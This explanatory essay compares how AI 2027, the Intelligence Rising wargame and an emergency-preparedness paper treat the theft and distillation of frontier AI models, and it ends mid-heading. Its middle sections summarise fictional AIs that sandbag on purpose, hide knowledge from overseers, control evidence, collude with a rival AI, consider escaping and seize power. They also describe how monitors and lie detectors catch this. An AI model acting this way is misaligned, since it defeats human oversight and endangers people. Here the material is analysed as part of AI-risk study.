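The number of exchanges shows how hard the companies tried, but it is weak evidence of how much they gained. Just Security acknowledges that outsiders have trouble measuring the gain, which probably depends on the skill being copied and on how well the company uses the data. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts, but all three accusers compete with the companies they accuse.

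Unlike a thief, a distiller still has to train a model, so it needs its own training chips and a decent model to start from. It usually copies some skills better than others. But it doesn't need a spy or a way into a data centre, and it can keep going after the victim notices. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. The operators also mixed their requests with unrelated traffic to hide the pattern, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Unlike China in 2026, a distiller therefore doesn't have to save its effort for one attempt.

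The main limit on distillation is the developer's release schedule. A rival that starts distilling Agent-3-mini on its release in July 2027 learns from a weaker version of a four-month-old model. From March to June, OpenBrain has already made progress that would have taken about 26 months without AI assistance, and the rival still has to collect the answers and train on them. Distillation could plausibly keep DeepCent four to seven months behind, but cutting the lag to two months would be difficult.

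Distillation probably makes theft matter less while developers release their best models soon after finishing them. A rival that can learn from those models every few months has less to gain from stealing the weights, particularly if theft would provoke a government into tightening security. That changes once developers keep their best models in-house. The two methods also work well together, because a rival with stolen weights can query the model as much as its chips allow and train a smaller model on the answers, and the developer cannot stop it by banning accounts.

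## How the theft bears on the race and slowdown endings

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, eight months after China steals Agent-2. By then OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person, and some OpenBrain researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee must decide whether to keep using it. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind. Without the theft, DeepCent would probably be about six months behind.

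### The October decision

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, so its goals are to succeed and to advance AI research, and it treats the company's honesty rules as an obstacle. OpenBrain has asked it to design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly plans to make loyal to itself.

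The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Agent-3, which helps monitor it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research (work on giving AIs the intended goals) with random noise added to them. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been doing badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but they fear that China would take the lead if only their company paused.

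Someone then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and foreign governments, including China's, call for a pause. The White House is also worried about how powerful OpenBrain has become, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that continuing to trust Agent-4 risks an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely. The CEO proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain gives Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

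OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, partly because it fears Chinese infiltration, so the model under suspicion also monitors the company's network. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say that the February theft led to this decision, but it would have given the company more reason to make it.

AI 2027 also describes it as very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. The committee would then have had no memo to discuss, and OpenBrain would presumably have kept using Agent-4 without a vote.

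### The race ending

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it slightly and edits the document describing how it should behave. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals stay the same. By November, Agent-4 has built Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 controls what evidence reaches the committee and offers the government a decisive victory over China. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

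DeepCent is now three months behind. China's General Secretary realises that the United States could use sufficiently advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own argument that AIs may be misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he lets the race continue.

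This refusal makes the argument from October look less sincere. The claim then was that OpenBrain couldn't slow down because China was too close and a treaty was unlikely. In November, China is further behind and asking for a treaty, but OpenBrain's leaders treat their larger lead as a reason to go on. They would probably have found a reason whatever the size of the lead.

A pause would have needed checks that both countries trusted. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the easiest pause to verify would be to switch off the chips and have inspectors confirm it. This would be very expensive, and each country would assume the other had hidden some chips. They estimate that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's earlier computing power could do research about 5% as fast. The theft makes such an agreement somewhat harder, because China could run its improved version of Agent-2 on the hidden chips,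 and American inspectors couldn't be sure China had deleted every copy.

By early 2028 DeepCent has a mildly superhuman model, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about America. Both governments set up AI-run industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year.

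In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to help both countries flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves the two misaligned AIs, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

China's AI is useful to Agent-5 in this ending, first as a threat that justifies an arms build-up and later as a partner. But humans have already lost by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues date humans' last plausible chance of keeping control to December 2027. If the theft helps cause the disaster, it does so mainly through the October vote and the months around it. A weaker Chinese AI in 2029 would have reduced Agent-5's need to compromise without helping anyone else.

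### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large.

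The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from previous weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its work. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict each other. With the help of a new lie detector, the team finds that Agent-4 had largely figured out how neural networks work internally and had hidden this knowledge so it could use it to control Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

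Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot much without the researchers noticing. It is also slower, speeding up algorithmic progress by only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Investigates Agent-4 and trains Safer-1 | Two months behind |
| November 2027 | Takes over most of the computing power of five American rivals | Catching up |
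| December 2027 | Has lost its lead | Has AIs of similar ability to OpenBrain's |
| January 2028 | Has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October | Suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned |
| February 2028 | Has Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200 | DeepCent-1 has a multiplier of 150 |
| April 2028 | Has Safer-4, far better than the best people in every field | Close behind |

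OpenBrain therefore uses up its whole lead finding out what Agent-4 was doing and rebuilding a model it can check. It recovers because it gets more chips. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so DeepCent can no longer make up for its lack of chips with brilliant human researchers.

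OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. China has had a copy of Agent-2 since February, so DeepCent has the starting point for a similar model. But it lacks OpenBrain's alignment expertise and isn't willing to give up speed. In January it knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects the same of DeepCent-1, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. It is under the same pressure that nearly stopped OpenBrain from dealing with Agent-4, and it picks a quick fix that seems promising to everyone present but doesn't work.

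China also wants a mutual slowdown in this ending. By December it fears that America's advantage in chips will become insurmountable, and it considers going to war if it can't get an agreement. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint international project and a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technical checks to ensure that the other complies, so they do nothing.

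The slowdown is short. In February Safer-3 gives the President three options, to hold back, race or make a deal, and he chooses to race. When OpenBrain builds Safer-4 in April, some people want more time to make sure it is aligned, because they won't be able to tell later if they got it wrong. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The committee rejected this argument in October but accepts it six months later, when the AI is much more capable.

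In June American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. Their suspicion is reasonable, given what they gained from stealing Agent-2. They agree to run tests themselves that Safer-4 designed, but DeepCent-2 has been in charge of their data centres' security and may have sabotaged the results.

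DeepCent-2 ends the race in July by secretly offering to betray China. It and Safer-4 agree to divide the resources of space, and Safer-4 gets most of them because the American side is stronger. They also write a peace treaty for the public. It requires both countries to replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI built to enforce the agreement. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole deal, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030, China's AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. People survive and prosper in this ending, although a small committee in the United States controls the AIs in 2028 and might never give up that power.

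### With DeepCent six months behind

The theft gives opponents of a slowdown their best argument and limits how long the United States can slow down before China catches up. It can't explain why the committee votes differently in the two endings, because the theft and China's two-month lag are the same in both.

The table below compares the scenario as written with a case in which DeepCent is six months behind in October. It assumes that DeepCent advances at the pace OpenBrain did when its models were at the same level, and that OpenBrain takes until January to build a safe model as capable as October's Agent-4.

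| | DeepCent two months behind | DeepCent six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's level in October 2027 | OpenBrain's in August 2027 | OpenBrain's in April 2027 |
| DeepCent matches October's Agent-4 in | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Position in January 2028 | DeepCent about one month ahead | OpenBrain about three months ahead |

In the story, OpenBrain and DeepCent are roughly level at the end of 2027. This is close to the first column, especially as American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by about 25%. That would stretch two months of catching up to nearly three. In the second column, OpenBrain could rebuild its model and still have half its lead. Its advantage might be larger than that, because DeepCent's shortage of chips would probably slow it.

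With a six-month lead, the committee's worried members could have proposed a three-month pause that didn't require a treaty, military strikes or the merger of six companies. If only two members changed their minds, a 6–4 vote for racing would become a 6–4 vote for slowing down. So the theft plausibly makes the race ending more likely, but we can't tell from the scenario by how much, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the outcome of both votes.

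A larger lead might not have made the committee more careful. Nobody knew in October that a safe replacement would take three months, and an estimate of a year would have made even a six-month lead look too small. Some committee members might also have wanted to exploit a large lead rather than spend it on safety, much as OpenBrain's leaders did in November when they were three months ahead. In August, American defence officials were already asking whether a six-month lead in AI would be enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless.

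Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan in August, when DeepCent is two months behind and losing ground. If China were six months behind instead, it would have more to fear and might act earlier or offer better terms for a treaty.

Apart from its effect on the lag, the February theft strengthens the feeling in Washington that the two countries are in an arms race, and in August the White House decides to concentrate entirely on winning. A committee appointed after several months of arms-race thinking would probably be wary of slowing down even if it received a reassuring estimate of the gap.

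### Criticism of the endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible. They then went back to the committee's decision and wrote what they thought would most likely lead to humans staying in control. They think slowing down is the better choice in October, but they don't endorse many of the decisions that follow. They also say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

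In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Max Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the piece, but it gives only his own views. One of his objections is that Agent-4 would foresee the committee's decision, since it could have read AI 2027 itself. He thinks it would then escape from OpenBrain's data centres or arrange for something to happen if the company shut it down.

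A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Thoughts on AI 2027* replied that escaping would be riskier for Agent-4 than staying, because OpenBrain would react much more harshly to an attempted escape than to lies about research, and because copies outside its data centres would fall behind other AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar argument in *AI 2027* but admit they could be wrong. They note that an AI might expect mild consequences for a failed escape because its developer is rushing to beat a rival. If so, a close Chinese competitor could make Agent-4 more willing to take the risk.

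Harms also thinks the slowdown ending overestimates people's ability to coordinate. He expects a country that goes back to a weaker model to be overtaken and, if both countries pause, people who want to go faster to start projects elsewhere. He thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. In the ending, OpenBrain is overtaken, or nearly so, by December. It recovers only because the government quickly more than doubles its chips, which depends on five rival companies agreeing to close their projects. That looks like one of the less likely steps in the ending, and without it a two-month lead would probably not have been enough.

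Harms doubts that China would use up valuable spies to steal Agent-2 by February 2027, but he doesn't think this matters much to the story. China could start nationalising its AI companies, American intelligence could notice, and Washington could react in much the same way. He thinks centralised research and better algorithms could bring China level with the United States, or even ahead, by August. The committee could then hear that China was dangerously close even if no one had stolen any weights.

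Gatlen, who published a long response to the scenario, isn't fully convinced that OpenBrain could contain Agent-4. He also doubts the deal between the AIs in the race ending. DeepCent's AI would have to check that a more capable partner wasn't deceiving it about the design of Consensus-1, and combining two sets of values in one system might take longer than the AIs have. He suggests they might prefer a lottery in which each AI's chance of surviving reflects its strength, though it would be just as hard to verify that the loser had been deleted. The doubts about the deal apply to the slowdown ending too, since its peace also depends on two AIs that don't trust each other building a third. If they couldn't, the arms race could continue or end in war, even with an aligned American AI.

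Gatlen also asks why DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while the other American companies fall behind. He quotes Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, who argues that AI progress will be so fast that a small lead in calendar time becomes a large gap in ability. That argument would apply to DeepCent too. The theft partly explains the difference, because DeepCent gets OpenBrain's best model in February and the other American companies don't.

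Even without the theft, OpenBrain's leaders could give the same reason for not slowing down if another American company were two months behind. But the US government could order both American companies to stop, as it effectively does in the slowdown ending. It could stop DeepCent only with China's agreement or by attacking China's data centres.

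## Theft in Intelligence Rising and other played exercises

In Intelligence Rising, the players decide whether to steal a rival's research. Some of their thefts, including some by the American side, have no counterpart in AI 2027.

### How a turn works

The game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version for eight people. On each government team, one person plays the American or Chinese president and another plays the head of the defence ministry. On each company team, one person plays the chief executive and another plays the head of the AI lab. The companies are Google's parent company, Alphabet, and China's Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu appear in some later sessions.

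A turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to a plan without knowing the others', and the facilitator resolves all the plans at once. In its plan, a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and takes two policy actions. These can be almost anything the players think of, such as poaching a rival's researchers, signing a treaty or blockading Taiwan. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two makes the players' attention scarce, as it is for real leaders.

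Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which progress in early technologies unlocks later ones. In the 2020 version, a team has "talent" points and rolls one die for each point it puts into a project. In later versions, the points also cover data and computing power. The tree used in the 43 reviewed games has two branches, one for language and knowledge of the world and one for AIs that learn by acting in complex environments. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

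The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and resist being hacked). Policy actions can raise these scores, and the scores help the facilitator decide which actions succeed. A state can also win by building up one of the three powers, so investing in cyber power can win the game directly as well as help the state steal research from whoever is ahead.

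Teams may keep their research or policy actions secret. The facilitator then resolves them in private, and the other teams carry on without knowing what happened.

### One theft, step by step

In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' review, the Chinese government secretly hacks into Alphabet, monitors its AI research and copies some of it.

China's players would probably plan this with Tencent's, because those two teams usually spend most of their turns at the same table. The operation takes one of the government's two policy actions, leaving one for everything else China does in those two years. Alphabet's players plan their own moves at the same time, so they can't react to the attack. If they expect an attack, they can use an action to pool their cyber power with the American government's.

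The facilitator then decides privately whether the operation works. Neither paper gives a formula for combining cyber power with the dice, and different facilitators resolve actions somewhat differently. For illustration, suppose each side rolls a ten-sided die and adds its cyber power, and the operation succeeds if China's total is higher.

| Cyber power (invented numbers) | Chance that the theft succeeds |
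|---|---|
| China 6, Alphabet 3 | 72% |
| China 6, Alphabet 6 | 45% |
| China 6, Alphabet and the US government 8 together | 28% |

Pooling defences helps a lot under this rule but doesn't make Alphabet safe from theft. The real games worked similarly, and some thefts succeeded even against pooled defences.

After a successful theft, the facilitator decides how much the copied research is worth. Suppose Alphabet has reached the third level of the tree and China the second, and the theft brings China up to the third. China can now try for the fourth level. If reaching it requires rolling at least one six, China has a 42% chance next turn with three dice, and Alphabet has a 67% chance with six dice. The theft raises China's level without giving it more dice, much as stealing Agent-2 gives DeepCent a model but no more chips. The game leaves out some of the difficulty of using stolen research.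 DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well, which is too short to matter in a two-year turn.

China also learns how far Alphabet's research has progressed, including any secret research. Alphabet's players keep planning around a lead they no longer have, unless the facilitator decides they noticed the intrusion. In the free-form games before the tabletop version, facilitators revealed hidden events in a discussion at the end, so a team could learn about a theft after it was too late to respond.

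### How often players steal

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets "one of the most common things seen in all games". Many victims didn't know about the theft until late in the game, when they learned that all their successful research might have been for nothing because they hadn't secured it.

The evidence that theft was common is mostly the memory of three facilitators, who ran all 43 games and also helped design the game and write the paper. Each listed the patterns they had noticed, and they then sorted the lists together in a session led by a fourth author who hadn't run any games. They had filled in record forms for only 17 games. The forms included a question about how prominent espionage and cyber operations had been, but the published findings don't include a count of thefts. The facilitators would probably have noticed something as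 dramatic as a theft, especially as they had to resolve the secret ones themselves, but "common" could mean 25 games or 40.

The findings also don't distinguish the theft of weights from the theft of research secrets. The two differ little in the game, because both advance the thief on the technology tree, and the review describes the secrets that teams steal as analogues of model weights. The game is therefore a poor way to study how the two kinds of theft differ, for instance whether a stolen model loses its value faster than a stolen method.

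The review's examples do give a good idea of who steals from whom.

| Thief | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Alphabet | Secret hacking, to monitor research and copy it |
| US government, helped by Microsoft | A secret Tencent project to build the most advanced AI | Joint cyber operation |
| Chinese government | Western AI companies | Bribing Chinese nationals who work there |
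| Chinese government and Tencent | Alphabet, close to building the most advanced AI | Joint cyber operation to stop the project or put themselves in a position to steal the technology |

Governments steal more often than companies, but companies also steal. In Intelligence Rising, American players have a reason to break into Chinese companies, which can do research in secret and so could be ahead without the Americans knowing. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain leads DeepCent clearly enough that the United States has little to steal.

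Theft attempts can be common across sessions even if players rarely choose them. In a four-turn session, four teams take 32 policy actions. If they used only one action in 20 to attempt a theft, about 80% of sessions would include at least one attempt. Four turns also cover eight years, so the games are weak evidence that a theft would happen as early as it does in AI 2027.

The rules may encourage stealing too. A team with a cyber power score and permission to act in secret will look for ways to use them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Avin and colleagues list espionage among the things players tried in the free-form games, which had no such scores. But that list only shows that espionage came up at least once in more than 30 events.

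In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people work on AI risk. Such players are more likely than most officials to see a leading AI model as worth stealing. They also risk nothing by attempting a theft, whereas a real government might lose spies or face sanctions.

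Avin and colleagues give one good reason to take players' choices seriously, citing research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted poorly when asked to imagine themselves in someone else's position, but groups that acted out the conflict were much more accurate. If this carries over to AI, the games are useful evidence that rivals would try to steal from each other, but not that they would succeed.

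### Stolen research and the end of the game

Teams often pursue the most advanced AI in secret, and winning then often depends on hacking rivals or keeping them out. Late in the game, cyber power matters mostly because it lets a team copy research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were surprised by how often one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power. This makes sense because the bloc that is behind in research gains more from stealing it, and it can build up cyber power in private, whereas everyone sees a military build-up.

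A theft in the final turn can change the result. All teams' actions take effect at the same time, so a bloc that expected to finish alone can find that its rival has the same technology and that no turns are left to regain its lead.

More than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team rolls separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. Theft can therefore make a bad ending more likely by adding another team. If each AI has a 70% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all of them are safe is 70% with one team, 49% with two and 34% with three. The thief's AI could also be less likely to be safe than the victim's if the thief copied the technology without the safety research.

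Several teams can finish together without theft. In the review's own example, several companies rush to use a published breakthrough. The two-year turns also make ties more likely, because two teams that are two months apart, like OpenBrain and DeepCent in October 2027, would usually finish on the same turn.

The players' behaviour gives little reason to think that a larger lead would make the leader more careful. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay. No team delayed over an immediate safety concern. Some games went better because players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone was close to finishing. But agreements to slow down or develop the technology together were rare, and players often broke them. The facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research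 capacity chose to cheat.

Spying can undermine such agreements, because a team that can steal research has an easy way to cheat and a team that fears theft has a reason to finish quickly. But a team that has hacked into a rival's lab can also discover that the rival is cheating. Players may have had few better ways to find out, because they rarely prioritized setting up audits of companies pursuing the most advanced AI.

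### An exercise with shorter rounds

The AI Futures Project offers outside groups a tabletop exercise that grew out of its work on AI 2027. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session in which each 30-minute round represented a few months. At this pace, a lead of a few months can matter. A thief could spend one round getting a stolen model to work and still be behind, and the victim could respond in the next.

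The exercise also treats the AI as a participant, which Adler played himself. He began with dice rolls, and the AI became more capable each round, including at training more powerful AIs. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a stolen AI is a team's property. If a team stole the AI in Adler's exercise, the facilitator would have to decide who played the copy and whether it had the same goals as the original. This would matter a great deal if the AI were misaligned, because the copy might work against the thief too.

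Whoever plays the AI has to guess how something much more intelligent would behave. Adler acknowledges that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would come up with. The exercise could therefore give a better idea of how governments would respond to a theft than of what the stolen AI would do.

### Can a theft start a war?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that, unless countries build safe AI together in a large international project, failing to secure AI systems is one of the most likely triggers for a full conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. They reason that a victim that loses its most important research at that stage probably won't have time to recover. They compare this to Nazi Germany capturing the main American atomic bomb sites in 1944, except that a modern thief could steal the research over a network.

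In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from getting the most advanced AI first, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. In the review's example of such an attack, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing the most advanced AI, either from its published research or by spying on it, and launch a cyber operation because they are afraid of losing. The example doesn't start with a theft, but espionage can contribute to this kind of attack by showing the second-placed bloc how far behind it is. A successful theft might make an attack less likely, because a bloc that already has the leader's research has less to fear.

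Some late thefts led to more cyberattacks or to military force, and others led to negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both blocs went on to roll for the safety of their AIs. The review doesn't report how often each outcome occurred.

Theft is so common in these games that, even with a full record, it would be hard to show that theft caused the wars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of the 43 games included a theft and ten included a war. Even if theft and war were unrelated, we would expect about nine of the ten games with a war to include a theft. A better test would compare games that had a late theft with similar games that didn't, but the review has no such comparison.

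Computer chips have a better-documented connection to military force than theft does. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted towards Taiwan mainly because it needed computing power, and its military invaded and took control of Taiwan's chip factories. This is a rough figure from the same three facilitators, who give no comparable figure for theft.

The end of a session may also be more violent than the end of a real race, because players who know the game is nearly over have little reason to worry about the later consequences of an attack. A facilitator who thinks races are dangerous is also more likely to describe a tense situation as getting worse. The game's global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and, according to the review, typically falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

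Most of the people playing the Chinese government were from Europe or the United States. The facilitators noticed that these players were more comfortable in Western roles, but weren't sure that comfort made players more accurate. A Chinese attack in the game is therefore evidence about how Western AI specialists expect China to behave, and Chinese officials might see the situation very differently.

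The games support the idea that a late theft can suddenly upset a race, and that a losing side may turn to force. The claim that theft is among the most likely causes of war is plausible, but it rests mainly on the facilitators' judgement.

The players seemed to think that using cyber power broke fewer norms than using military force, which suggests that a government might respond to a theft with something short of war, as the United States does in AI 2027. But the facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up an army, perhaps because a team could do it in secret. A government that discovers a theft late in the race may not know what else its rival can do.

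## What each exercise assumes about detection

A government must know about a theft before it can retaliate or close the route the thief used. In AI 2027, OpenBrain finds out the same morning. In Intelligence Rising, a team may not find out until the game is nearly over. A 2024 paper on emergency planning includes the theft of a model but does not specify whether the victim ever finds out.

### AI 2027's accounts of the theft

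In AI 2027, an AI agent that runs on Agent-1 and monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices an unusual transfer in February 2027. It alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. In an accompanying box, the AI Futures Project says the thieves either fooled the live monitoring or switched it off. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month.

The story and the box can both be right if the thieves evaded the checks that run during a transfer and the Agent-1 agent found the traces soon afterwards. That would explain why OpenBrain knew about the theft by morning but hadn't stopped it. The operation takes less than two hours, so even a slightly delayed alert would come too late. This reading is generous, though, because an agent that monitors traffic sounds a lot like live monitoring, and neither the story nor the box explains what revealed the transfer.

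The amount of data alone might not have revealed the theft. OpenBrain's data centre can send out about 100 GB a second, and the thieves would use about 0.35% of that if they spread their 2.5 TB evenly over two hours. They would use a quarter of it if all 25 compromised servers sent their pieces at the same moment, at the limit of 1 GB a second each. Sending the data faster therefore makes the theft easier to detect, though an agent that also checked where the data was going might notice the slower transfer too.

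The story has the theft discovered on the first morning, the most favourable end of Dean's "within a month" range. The security professionals he polled put the chance of discovery within a month at slightly under half. Dean's forecast is also about when the government finds out. In the story this happens quickly because OpenBrain tells the government straight away, but a real company might want to investigate first.

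Attribution is quick in the story as well. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable", but the thieves send the data through several channels that hide its destination, and Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time. Proof of a state operation therefore wouldn't show that China was responsible. The account of the theft doesn't explain how American officials rule out Russia before they attack DeepCent.

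### The cost of a month's delay

Detecting the theft a month later would make little difference to what DeepCent gets from the stolen copy, because its research speeds up whether or not OpenBrain has noticed. Agent-2 triples the pace of that research, so in a month DeepCent could make the progress that would take it up to three months without AI help, about twice what it managed with its own models. The American cyberattacks would start later, but they do little at this stage.

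The larger harm is that the route into OpenBrain stays open. A thief who came back after a month could take what OpenBrain had developed since the first theft, equivalent to three or four months of progress without AI help, and possibly Agent-3, which appears in March. OpenBrain would probably also start moving from SL3 to SL5 later, although Dean gives the theft as only part of the reason for that move.

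A government that takes a month to discover a theft has a manageable problem in February, but by August the same delay may lose it the race. In August, OpenBrain makes about 25 months of unassisted progress in one calendar month, which is more than its entire six-month lead was worth in February (about 14 months).

### Secrets that leave unnoticed

In AI 2027, Chinese spies have already been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets, and occasionally its code, for years, and OpenBrain has failed to stop them.

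Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the employees with broad access to secrets were passing them on in 2024, which he says is roughly the rate of spying among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes the share peaks at 1% in 2026, when about 2,000 employees have such access, giving about 20 informants. In 2027 OpenBrain cuts the group to around 200 people, but one informant remains in it until August.

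OpenBrain fails to find about 20 spies for years, yet it detects a two-hour theft of its weights the same morning. Secrets that spies memorize are harder to detect than a large transfer, but the two kinds of theft are connected. An insider with administrator access makes the theft of the weights possible, and other informants could tell China how the monitoring works and whether anyone had noticed the theft. China would then know if it was safe to try again. A company with that many spies seems less likely to detect the theft the same morning than the story suggests.

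### Thefts that players never hear about

The facilitator of Intelligence Rising resolves secret thefts in private, so the victim learns of one only if the facilitator decides to reveal it. According to Avin and colleagues, facilitators of the early games reported results either directly to the team concerned or to everybody in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. If a facilitator told only the thief, the victim would lose at least one turn, which is two years in the tabletop version.

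Many victims learn of a theft only late in the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many ever learned of one or how long it took them. They also don't distinguish victims who detected an intrusion from those who realised there had been a theft when a rival suddenly caught up. The distinction matters because a team that looks for intruders might find them in time, but one that waits for its rival to use the stolen research will nearly always be too late.

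The facilitators worked mostly from memory, so they may have overestimated how often victims eventually discovered a theft. A theft that overturned a game is easier to remember than one that nobody noticed and changed nothing. The facilitators also found it harder to follow the whole game world in online games, with many video calls and private messages at once. Some secret thefts could have dropped out of the story because the facilitator lost track of them.

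The game handles broken treaties in more detail than theft. The facilitator tells teams how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort went into verification. A similar rule for theft would let a team use an action to look for intruders and improve its chance of finding them. The games could then show whether players would use their actions on detection, rather than only whether the facilitator chose to grant it.

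### A stolen model as a government emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could handle three AI emergencies: a developer losing control of an AI, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and a publicly released model helping people make biological weapons. For each emergency, the paper describes a plausible course of events, lists ways to detect, prevent or respond to the threat, and then looks for gaps.

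In the stolen-weights vignette, an American developer has a model that makes AI research about ten times faster. The company plans to stop development for at least a few months because the model's safeguards aren't ready. It has invested heavily in security but couldn't keep out a state. American intelligence has picked up some signs that foreign actors know about the model and may be planning to steal it. One of these actors then takes the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The actor either loses control of the new models or uses them to attack other countries.

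Wasil and colleagues concentrate on warning signs because, they write, detecting a theft afterwards is easier but less useful. They don't describe anyone discovering the theft. Intelligence agencies could watch internet traffic, foreign communications and public sources for evidence of a plan. The government could then lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected thief or disrupt its hackers before they act. For the most dangerous systems, it could move the research to a secure national laboratory.

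The theft vignette has no response stage, although the loss-of-control vignette has one that begins with the first 48 hours. Wasil and colleagues explain that nobody can take back weights once they have spread, so the government has few options beyond coordinating with everyone who holds a copy.

The paper is right that the government can't recover the weights, but it understates the value of late detection. The developer in its vignette is about to pause work for three months. If the developer doesn't know about the theft, the thief could use the stolen model during that pause to make the equivalent of up to 30 months of unassisted progress, or less if the thief is short of chips. A developer that knew could shorten the pause or ask the government to step in. Late detection is also useful in AI 2027, where OpenBrain can still protect its next model after losing Agent-2.

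The gaps that Wasil and colleagues identify fall into three stages.

| Stage | Gap |
|---|---|
| Detection | Developers had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a dangerous ability that their staff noticed in some other way |
| Escalation | An official who received a warning might not know whom to tell, and senior officials might not see why it mattered |
| Response | Officials have had little time to plan for such emergencies, and the theft of the weights removes many of their options |

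The reporting duty came from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the detection gap has probably widened, at least in terms of formal requirements.

To close the gaps, Wasil and colleagues recommend regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline for warnings, government auditors inside the companies and emergency drills. These would mostly help officials learn what a model can do. An auditor with access to security information might hear about a theft early, but somebody at the company would usually have to notice it first. The proposals are therefore better suited to getting information from a company to its government faster than to helping the company discover a theft sooner.

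### Why a storyteller might want an alarm

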